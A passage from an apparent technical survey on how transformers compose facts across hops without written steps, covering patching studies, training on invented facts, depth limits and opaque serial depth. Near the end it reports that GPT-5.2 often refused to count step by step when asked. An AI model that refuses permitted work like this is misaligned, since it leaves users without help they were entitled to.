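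The best predictor of how strong a trace the intermediate result leaves was how the network represents the task's inputs and outputs. Each input word and each possible output has its own list of numbers. If adding one fixed list to the numbers for any film title gives roughly the numbers for its director's birth year, the network could reach the year through that single shift, without identifying the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted such a shift for each task on 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the others. The better it worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result. Across tasks, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in the trace (r² = 0.65), and the average for five models was 66%. Accuracy had little to do with whether the model used the direct shift or computed the intermediate result first.

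This relationship rests on only 12 tasks for Llama 3 3B, three of which combine antonyms with translation. It also weakened to an r² of 0.30 when the researchers read the states with a version of Patchscopes. The birth years are another reason for doubt, because Llama 3 splits 1942 into "194" and "2" and the analysis follows only the first piece. At that point the model needs only the decade, which a film's title may suggest.

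A patching experiment gives better evidence that the two methods differ. A German version of the antonym task leads from "philosophical" to "practical" and then to "praktisch". Copying a state from this run into the Spanish run for "bogus" could produce "práctico", a mixed answer that is correct for neither question. The model can reach it only by applying the Spanish step to the copied antonym. Across the antonym tasks, these patches lowered the original answer's score by 0.95 on average and raised the mixed answer's by 0.20. They usually removed the original answer without fully replacing it with the mixed one, but the gain shows that later layers used the intermediate result. Examples without a readable intermediate result responded differently, with smaller effects in the company tasks.

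When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, they could also read intermediate results in many failures. A model can therefore find the bridge entity and still answer incorrectly, or answer correctly when no bridge entity is readable.

### A test that could separate the accounts

The two-stage and recall-and-extract accounts explain most of the same evidence. In both, the bridge entity can appear early at the song title, and the final selection happens in the deeper layers. Both also explain why the answer is harder to read in failures and why back-patching helps, since a late state may contain the bridge entity, traces of the answer, or both. Early answers and missing bridge entities are evidence against a strict version of the two-stage account, in which every answer passes through every hop in order. Recall-and-extract includes the hop-by-hop route as one possibility, so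 it can accommodate almost any order and is testable only if it predicts when each route will determine the answer.

A good test would put the two routes to the answer in conflict. A researcher could choose a question for which "Lula" is readable early at the last word, leave that trace unchanged, and replace Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson in the middle layers. If the model then names Jackson's mother, Katherine, the answer depends on the bridge entity. If it still answers "Lula", early recall is enough. The Dallas experiment came close to this, and the answer followed the replaced state even though a direct link to Austin was active. However, that was a single two-hop question, and some of Lindsey and colleagues' other swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. Questions with three or four hops would be more informative, because the inversions are most common in them.

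The accounts suggest different repairs for these failures. If the bridge entity arrives too late, inserting it into an early layer should be enough, provided the inserted state comes from a sentence that doesn't mention the answer. If the early layers recall too little about the second hop, strengthening the trace of the answer at the last word should work better. *Patchscopes* tested a repair similar to the first, moving the result of one step to where the next step could use it. This corrected some failures, but only 46 of the paper's 1,104 questions were suitable for the test.

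## What training lets a model combine two facts

A model can learn a fact and still be unable to use it as a second hop, possibly because of its training data. Researchers can test this by training models on invented facts and controlling the form in which each one appears.

### One invented fact or two

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. To give the models practice, the training data for 450 pairs also included the two-hop question (for example, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with written steps and once without. The models saw only the single facts for the other 243 pairs and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

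All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models, on average, assigned the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question.

Storing facts in the wrong order of layers can't fully explain the failure. If facts were stored at random depths, the first would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance, although this training also weakened the model's recall of the individual facts.

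Putting both facts in the same training document raised Llama's accuracy above chance. But the model may simply have linked Russ to Showing because the two names appeared together. When facts about ten other couples separated the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance.

In the last experiment, only one of the two facts was invented. For example, Llama learned that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language, Martin Odersky. The experiment used 17 small sets of such facts, and the training included no two-hop examples. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. If few of these answers were guesses, it combined the facts in about 30% of the cases where it knew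 the real one.

Because Nadia is fictional, the model can't have memorised a link from her to Odersky. Balesni and colleagues found the contrast with the fully invented pairs surprising and left it unexplained. In preliminary tests, it wasn't accounted for by the learning rate, the length of training or the number of paraphrases. In the half-invented pairs, the invented fact was always the first hop.

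### Practised and isolated facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented the relations as well as the entities. They linked each of 2,000 entities to others through 20 relations, which gives 40,000 facts, and trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch. The training data stated every fact by itself and also included two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts. Each example gave a starting entity and two relations, and the model had to produce the final entity. A fact is *practised* here if it occurs in two-hop training examples, and *isolated* if the training data only ever state it alone.

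After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted more than 99% of its training examples, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions about practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. When training continued for around 50 times as long, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

A likely reason is that combining facts takes less storage than memorising the combinations. With 38,000 practised facts and 7.2 two-hop examples for each, a network that memorises everything has to store 38,000 + 273,600 = 311,600 items. A network that looks up one fact in its lower layers and the next in its upper layers needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values during training, eventually favours the solution that stores less.

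The experiments fit this account. Stronger weight decay and more two-hop examples per fact each made the network generalise sooner. With 18 examples per fact, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at the same ratio made no difference.

Wang and colleagues' model never learned to combine isolated facts, even after two million training steps, but they tested only questions in which both facts were isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions that mix an isolated fact with a practised one, which gives four types of test. Each type has two letters, one for each hop in order, with I for practised ("in-distribution") and O for isolated ("out-of-distribution"). The table shows the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues, who traced two-hop failures to the upper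 layers of small networks, measured in August 2026 with the same kind of data.

| Test type | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | About 100% |
| OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| IO | Practised | Isolated | Near 0% |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% |

An isolated fact can therefore serve as the first hop but not as the second. The network also learned the II type first and the OI type much later.

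Training a model to use a fact as the first hop doesn't teach it to use that fact as the second. Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of every training example but kept them as first hops. The network then failed questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its performance on other questions didn't drop. In a related test, the more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the sooner the network learned to use it as one.

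This pattern could explain the results with Russ and Nadia. The fully invented test questions are type OO, because the models had seen those facts only on their own. The question about Nadia is type OI if Llama's pretraining text used the fact about Scala's creator as a second hop, perhaps in a phrase such as "the man who created the language we use". Nobody has checked whether it did. If this explanation is right, models should also fail to combine a natural first fact with an invented second one, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that combination.

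### What the upper layers fail to learn

Wang and colleagues examined their network after grokking and found the first lookup in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. The network needs every fact in its lower layers to answer single-fact questions. Training pushes it to store another copy in the upper layers only if training examples use the fact as a second hop.

Their other task supports this account. The network had to compare two entities, for example by age, after learning each one's age separately. It could look up both ages at once in the same layers, so it didn't need a second copy of any fact. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose ages were isolated facts.

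Zhang and colleagues tested the two halves of the network separately, starting with the lower layers. By layer 5 of 8, the bridge entity in a two-hop question could be read from the network's internal state. They replaced that state with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity, as if replacing the result of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with that of "the singer of 'Sir Duke'". Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Replacement states from practised facts began to preserve the correct answer as the network learned II questions, and those from isolated facts did so as it learned OI questions. By then, the lower layers were producing the bridge entity in the same format for both kinds of fact.

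The common format matters more than whether the logit lens can decode the bridge entity. In Ye and colleagues' network, the logit lens decoded bridge entities reached through practised facts 92% of the time while the network was still only memorising.

When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just turn it into an output, but in two-hop questions the upper layers still have to look something up. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple linear map from the state at layer 5 to the final state. It was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions.

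Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 barely reduced accuracy on single-fact questions. Blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge entity in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Learning an isolated fact therefore teaches the upper layers to output its answer, but not to find it.

These tests show where the second lookup happens, but they don't prove that missing practice causes the failures. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to proving it. They fed the isolated facts into layer 6 as internal states and trained the upper layers to give the answers, alternating this with ordinary training. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, even though they added no two-hop examples containing isolated facts.

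### Using the same layers twice

Another remedy is to let both hops use the same stored facts, for example with a looped transformer. Zhang and colleagues ran four layers twice instead of eight different layers once. The first pass finds the bridge entity, and the second pass can look up anything the four layers store about it, including isolated facts.

For this to work, the result of the first pass has to resemble an ordinary input. Sharing the layers encourages this, because the same weights must process both. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's state for a bridge entity it had inferred with its state for the same entity when it appeared in the text. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in the ordinary one.

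The table gives the looped networks' accuracy. The natural facts come from Wikidata, and the researchers again controlled which ones appeared in two-hop training examples.

| Network and facts | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, natural | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, natural | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

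The exact figures are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives the looped network about 80% on OI questions and 60% on OO questions. Both sets of figures are far above the ordinary network's near-zero OO score. Depth still mattered, since a looped network with only four layers in total scored about 10% on OO questions.

Giving the upper layers their own copy of every fact worked less well. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper half separately on all the facts, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on IO questions, but it reached only 4% on OO questions and fell from over 80% to 6% on OI questions. Besides the fact itself, the upper layers need the bridge entity in a form they can use. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in large models, where the same entity has to be the output of one lookup and the input of the next.

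### Changing the examples instead

An ordinary network can also learn to combine isolated facts if it sees them in a different position. The relation is the second symbol in a single fact, but the second relation in a two-hop question is the third symbol. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) added another version of every fact to the training data, with a meaningless placeholder in front that moves the relation into third place. Their eight-layer network eventually answered essentially all OO questions, compared with almost none without these versions.

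The network needed the shifted versions of both practised and isolated facts. It partly succeeded with shifted versions of only some isolated facts, but it couldn't combine even practised facts when trained without two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to the network's learned method for two-hop questions, and that the isolated facts then benefit from the same connection.

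Their result shows that an ordinary transformer can use a fact as a second hop even if that fact never occurred in a two-hop example, contrary to the strongest reading of the earlier experiments. But their main experiments used only 200 entities and 20 relations, and every question had three symbols. In natural language, the second relation has no fixed position, so adding a placeholder may not help there.

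### Invented people in ordinary English

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) tested the role of training data with 100,000 invented people. Each had one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. All of them appeared in short biographies, and half also appeared in extra pretraining text, which in most versions contained two-hop statements. People in the other half had friends and enemies only among themselves, so they never appeared in a two-hop statement.

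The researchers pretrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each version and fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. The table gives two-hop accuracy for five of the nine versions, on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed half.

| Extra pretraining text | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts in database format | 1% | 1% |
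| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge person | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave the name out | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop database entries that leave the name out | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and database entries, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if those people appeared in two-hop contexts during pretraining. The results for people who did not appear in such contexts are consistent with the near-zero scores on OO questions. They don't show whether one of these people could serve as the first hop, because no question links the two groups.

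The scores for exposed people are weaker evidence that the model combined two facts. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the answers may have appeared in pretraining. A sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" states a two-hop answer, and a model can memorise it like any other fact. This would also explain why sentences that name the friend didn't help. After "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in", the model can predict Ashford from Delia's name alone, without linking Ashford to Marcus.

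A breakdown by attribute supports the same conclusion. The model with the best two-hop score, 76%, correctly named an exposed person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, although every two-hop question uses one of them as the bridge. The model must have reached at least some of its correct answers without the bridge. But the paper also reports that this model was 99% accurate on single facts, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown.

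### Two hops after a trillion tokens

Allen-Zhu asked whether ordinary web text teaches models to follow two hops when they don't have to recall any facts. The study, written up in November 2026, covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on one trillion tokens. The prompt gives birth years for three people. It then introduces three more, each of whom shares a birth year with someone in the first group, and asks when one of these newcomers was born. It is seven short sentences long, and guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

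Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat guessing, scoring about 50%. A model would get this score by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5. This advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. The same transformers almost always found a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so they struggled to follow the link.

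These were base models, with no later training in answering questions. Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments suggest that the models lacked suitable training examples. In those experiments, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned a multi-hop lookup task when its data included the task throughout training. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, but the 64 runs don't test whether early examples work better than late ones.

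### Why frontier models score higher

In January 2026, the best model answered 60% of two-hop questions from memory without written steps, far more than these experiments might suggest. One reason for the gap is that the near-zero scores apply only to facts that weren't practised as second hops. Small networks answered nearly all new questions about practised facts. To get from Tesla's age to radon, a model doesn't need to have seen the two together, but on Ye and colleagues' account it must have used the step from 86 to radon as the second hop of another question.

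GPT-4o usually combined two facts successfully when the bridge entity was a country but rarely when it was a year, and it stayed at chance on pairs of invented facts. A lack of layers or parameters can't easily explain such different results from one model. The result on invented facts is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service may teach GPT-4o new facts poorly.

Web text may give models the necessary practice, and more of it for countries than for years, but this is a conjecture because outsiders can't count second-hop uses in secret training data. Indirect evidence suggests that being able to recall a fact isn't enough to combine it with another. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. Facts were more useful for new inferences if a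 simple linear method could easily read them from the model before fine-tuning, and this predicted their usefulness better than recall did. But the inferences in that study follow statistical patterns rather than two-hop chains.

The evidence on whether larger models combine facts better is mixed. Karmim and colleagues' models scored 1% on unexposed people at both 124 million and 774 million parameters when pretraining included no two-hop statements. Wang and colleagues' larger networks learned in fewer steps but failed on the same type of question. All of these networks are tiny by current standards. In Allen-Zhu's study, however, only the largest transformers beat guessing. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that larger models combine natural facts better, although those models may have memorised more of the answers.

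Frontier models may also benefit from having more layers, which leave room for extra copies of a fact and for a later second lookup. None of these experiments varies depth in a frontier model while keeping its data fixed. Researchers could test whether reusing layers helps at full scale by teaching GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, single facts about Russ and Hay and then asking for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. If it answered correctly without written steps, looping would probably help large models as well as small ones. If it stayed at chance, as GPT-4o did, the benefit might be limited to small networks, or fine-tuning might be a poor way to teach facts that a model can combine.

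## How many steps a transformer of fixed depth can take

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. The limit depends on whether the network has the best possible weights, the weights that training finds, or the weights of a particular deployed model. Most theorems concern the best possible weights. A proof that five layers can follow eight arrows shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. An impossibility proof covers all possible weights, so it applies to every trained model of that size.

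### Eight hops in three joins

Suppose a prompt lists the arrows 0 → 1, 1 → 2 and so on up to 7 → 8, and the model has to name the node eight hops from 0. If it follows one arrow per layer, it needs eight layers. But a transformer processes all positions in the text at once, so it can work on the parts of the path starting at each node in parallel.

At the start, each node's position stores a jump of one arrow. In the next layer, each position reads the jump stored at the node where its own jump lands and joins the two. Node 0 joins 0 → 1 and 1 → 2 into 0 → 2, and node 2 gets 2 → 4 in the same way.

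| Joins so far | Jump from node 0 | Jump from node 2 | Jump from node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to 1 | to 3 | to 5 |
| 1 | to 2 | to 4 | to 6 |
| 2 | to 4 | to 6 | to 8 |
| 3 | to 8 | past the end | past the end |

Each layer can join two jumps into one twice as long, so following k hops takes about log₂ k layers. With 32 such layers, a network could in principle follow more than four billion hops, compared with 32 at one hop per layer. The path merging that Saparov and colleagues found in trained networks works on the same principle.

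Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, gave an exact construction of a transformer for a task on strings of letters. Each hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the letter that follows that occurrence. In "baebcabebdea", the final a leads to b, and that b leads to c. Every hop goes backwards, so the construction works even though tokens can't attend to later ones. It uses ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops. For eight hops, that is two layers to find the single hops and three to join them.

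Sanford and colleagues showed that small networks can also learn such solutions through training. In networks trained on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops, four layers were enough for about 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, and the attention patterns resembled those in the construction. The easier tasks in the mixture may have helped the networks learn the harder ones.

Trained transformers don't always use the shortcut. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that was trained to find paths in trees and moved up one level of the tree with each layer.

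### Why stored facts may not allow doubling

Doubling works only if every jump is available from the start at its own position, as it is when the prompt lists the arrows. This isn't the case when the model answers from memory. In the question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", no position represents Stevie Wonder until the first lookup finishes, so the network can't look up his mother before then.

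The model could skip the intermediate step if its weights already stored the combined fact, but there are far more combined facts than single ones. In the invented world of Wang and colleagues, each of the 2,000 entities is the subject of 20 facts. That makes 40,000 single facts and 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop combinations.

This explanation is plausible but unproved. It fits the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on multi-hop questions when the prompt contained the lookup tables. Pan and colleagues also cite a study in which the training data needed to learn k hops without written steps grew exponentially with k, although starting with easier examples considerably reduced the amount needed.

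### The function-composition argument

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved a limit on a single layer. The prompt lists the mothers of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then the professions of n people ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother.

The proof turns this into a conversation among three people. Grace knows all the mothers, Faye knows all the professions, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so her message has to cover everyone's.

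If there are n possible professions, Faye's list could be any of nⁿ lists, and she needs log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits to identify hers. With fewer bits, at least two lists must produce the same message. Those lists give different professions for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.

An attention layer has the same problem. Each of its H heads takes a weighted average over the text, to which Faye's part contributes d + 1 numbers of p bits each. Xavier therefore receives H(d + 1)p bits from Faye. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes be wrong.

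For example, 32 heads with 128 numbers of 16 bits each can pass on 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, which is too few for lists of more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and randomly chosen facts, the layer gives a wrong answer at least 17% of the time. This lower bound on the error rate never rises above one third, however long the lists are.

This result needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to transformers with one layer. Peng and colleagues go too far when they call composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture", because a network with a second layer can first identify Helen and then look up the fact about her.

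Peng and colleagues note that the argument also applies to a one-hop question, such as "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, if one layer has to answer at the last token. The difficulty is that a layer has to select what to attend to before it has the information that identifies the relevant fact.

### Proofs for several layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit on multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. The task is to apply L functions in sequence. A small transformer with L + 1 layers can do this, but one with L layers would have to be much larger.

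This is consistent with the doubling construction, which doesn't work when the query comes last in the prompt. Most steps need a piece of the query as well as the previous result, and earlier positions can't attend to the query, so they can't compose the functions in advance. An encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other, needs only about log L layers. Putting the query first should also make doubling possible.

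The theorem does not directly apply to prompts of realistic length. It applies when H × d × p is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is the prompt length and L is the number of layers. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With the head sizes used above, H × d × p is 65,536, so the prompt would have to be at least about 10¹²³³ tokens long.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the result to networks that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. Even a very large number of linear layers can't make up for one missing layer of full attention. Recurrent layers, which carry a running state along the text, may help more. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers two-function composition with a single attention layer. Adding recurrent layers lowers the proved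 minimum size from order n log n to order √n, but nobody knows whether √n is enough.

### What written steps add

The main theoretical limit on transformers that answer in one pass is a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1, so the circuits can count. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

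Writing out steps removes the limit because the model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps.

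| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as tracking the order of five objects |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each generated token records one step of the machine. On the next pass, the transformer adds up the machine's earlier movements to find its place on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. The construction uses idealised attention and a slightly modified network.

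The last row also implies that no chain of polynomial length can solve every Countdown puzzle unless P = NP, because Countdown with any number of inputs is NP-complete.

He and colleagues tested the theory with small transformers that tracked rearrangements of five objects. Those trained to write a chain of running results were correct at every length from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Without a chain, networks were accurate only up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers.

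Filler tokens can't replace a chain's serial steps, because they only add room for parallel work. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth with enough filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that filler increases what these transformers can compute within that limit, consistent with the gains measured in recent models. He and colleagues prove a matching limit for trained models. If a chain is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, accuracy can't exceed what a shallow circuit could achieve.

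### Limits that depend on conjectures

One forward pass provably stays inside TC⁰, but there is often no proof that a given task lies outside it. The table lists the main conjectures involved.

| Conjecture | Meaning | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Some problems that circuits of depth about log n can solve are beyond circuits of fixed depth | One pass can't track five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements |
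| L ≠ NL | A machine with about log n bits of memory can solve more problems if it can also guess | One pass can't determine whether two nodes are connected in every directed graph |
| L ≠ P | Some problems with polynomial-time algorithms need more than about log n bits of memory | One pass can't evaluate every computation graph |
| One versus two cycles | Computers with small memories need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of half the size | Following k hops takes about log k layers, unless the network is very wide |

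None of these four is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't settle any of them. Still, the refutation is a good reason to treat the limits in the last column as conditional on the four, which were all open when the papers that rely on them appeared.

These limits also apply only to large enough inputs. Peng and colleagues point out that their memory-based limits matter only when a task has more than about log N dependent steps, which is roughly 20 for a prompt of a million tokens.

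They also suggest that the limits largely explain the failures Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication and logic puzzles. This is unconvincing for multiplication, because it is an easy special case that lies in TC⁰, even though evaluating computation graphs may be hard in general.

### How many steps a model has to write

Some tasks need a long chain of thought no matter how well the model reasons. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to complete k hops, unless the layer is very wide.

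Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, studied a simplified model of a transformer. Wherever the text is cut in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can pass from the first part to the second for each new token. Within this model, they proved the following minimum lengths:

- Deciding whether a string of n digits has more ones than zeros takes a number of tokens proportional to n.
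- Deciding whether two numbers in a list of n add up with the last one to a multiple of m also takes a number proportional to n.
- Deciding whether a path connects two nodes takes a number proportional to the number of arrows.

A transformer needs only k tokens of chain of thought to follow k links in a list, however long the list is, so a long input doesn't always require a long chain.

The proofs don't depend on a conjecture, but the simplified model may be too restrictive. A real attention head can determine whether more than half the digits are ones by averaging them all at once, if its numbers are precise enough. Similarly, Tomlinson and colleagues cite a proof that parity takes a number of steps proportional to n when each head can attend to only one position, yet parity is in TC⁰. So Pan and colleagues are wrong to give parity as an example of a problem that fixed-depth transformers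 can't solve.

Tests of GPT-5.2 agree better with the simplified model. On inputs of size 5 to 101, its accuracy without reasoning soon fell to chance on all three tasks. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to input size.

A limit of 50 or 100 words restored only part of the lost accuracy. With a 200-word limit, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on the matching and path tasks even at size 101, so its usual reasoning was longer than necessary. On the counting task, it often refused to count step by step in its visible answer.

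### Graph search with more layers

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi examined what extra layers add when a model performs a depth-first search and writes down each node it moves to.

The size of a one-layer transformer (heads × width × precision) must grow in proportion to N² just to identify the only edge out of a given node in a dense graph with N nodes. With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough for the whole search. These results do not rely on unproven conjectures, and the proof checker Lean has verified them.

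With k layers, where k is at least three, the model can check before it moves which neighbours lead to a goal up to 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ arrows away from the current node. This limit is 2 arrows with three layers, 5 with five and 1,025 with thirteen. Each extra layer doubles the distance the network can search beyond a neighbour, as in the doubling construction.

A thirteen-layer network with ideal weights and enough width for all the nodes could therefore choose the right branch in DeepRD's hardest graphs, which have a lookahead of 800. Depth alone can't explain why the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which could also write out its steps, collapsed at a lookahead of about 100 to 200.

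The construction has two important limitations. It lets every token attend to every other, unlike ordinary language models, and seeing further doesn't guarantee a shorter path or a faster search in the worst case.

Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers only a two-layer network. They fixed the first layer and trained part of the second on small graphs of a single shape with shuffled node labels. They proved that this network learns to search any graph with the same number of nodes. There is no such proof for the deeper networks, whose exponential gain has been shown only for ideal weights.

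### Measuring unwritten computation

Counting layers is a crude way to compare deployed models, because layers can contain different amounts of computation. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points where a person can read the result, such as two written tokens. Adding four numbers counts as two operations in a row, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

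These figures can't be converted into a number of hops, because a network that combines hops into longer jumps can cover many more hops at the same depth than one that takes a single hop per layer.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more precisely which points count as readable and use a slightly different set of operations. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

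L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, but doubling the width adds only 128.

By this measure, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write longer chains of thought.

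Other designs could change this quickly. If a model passes its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into text, the depths of the steps add up. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that repeatedly revises a draft. Its depth is up to 608,016, about 29 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

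OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.
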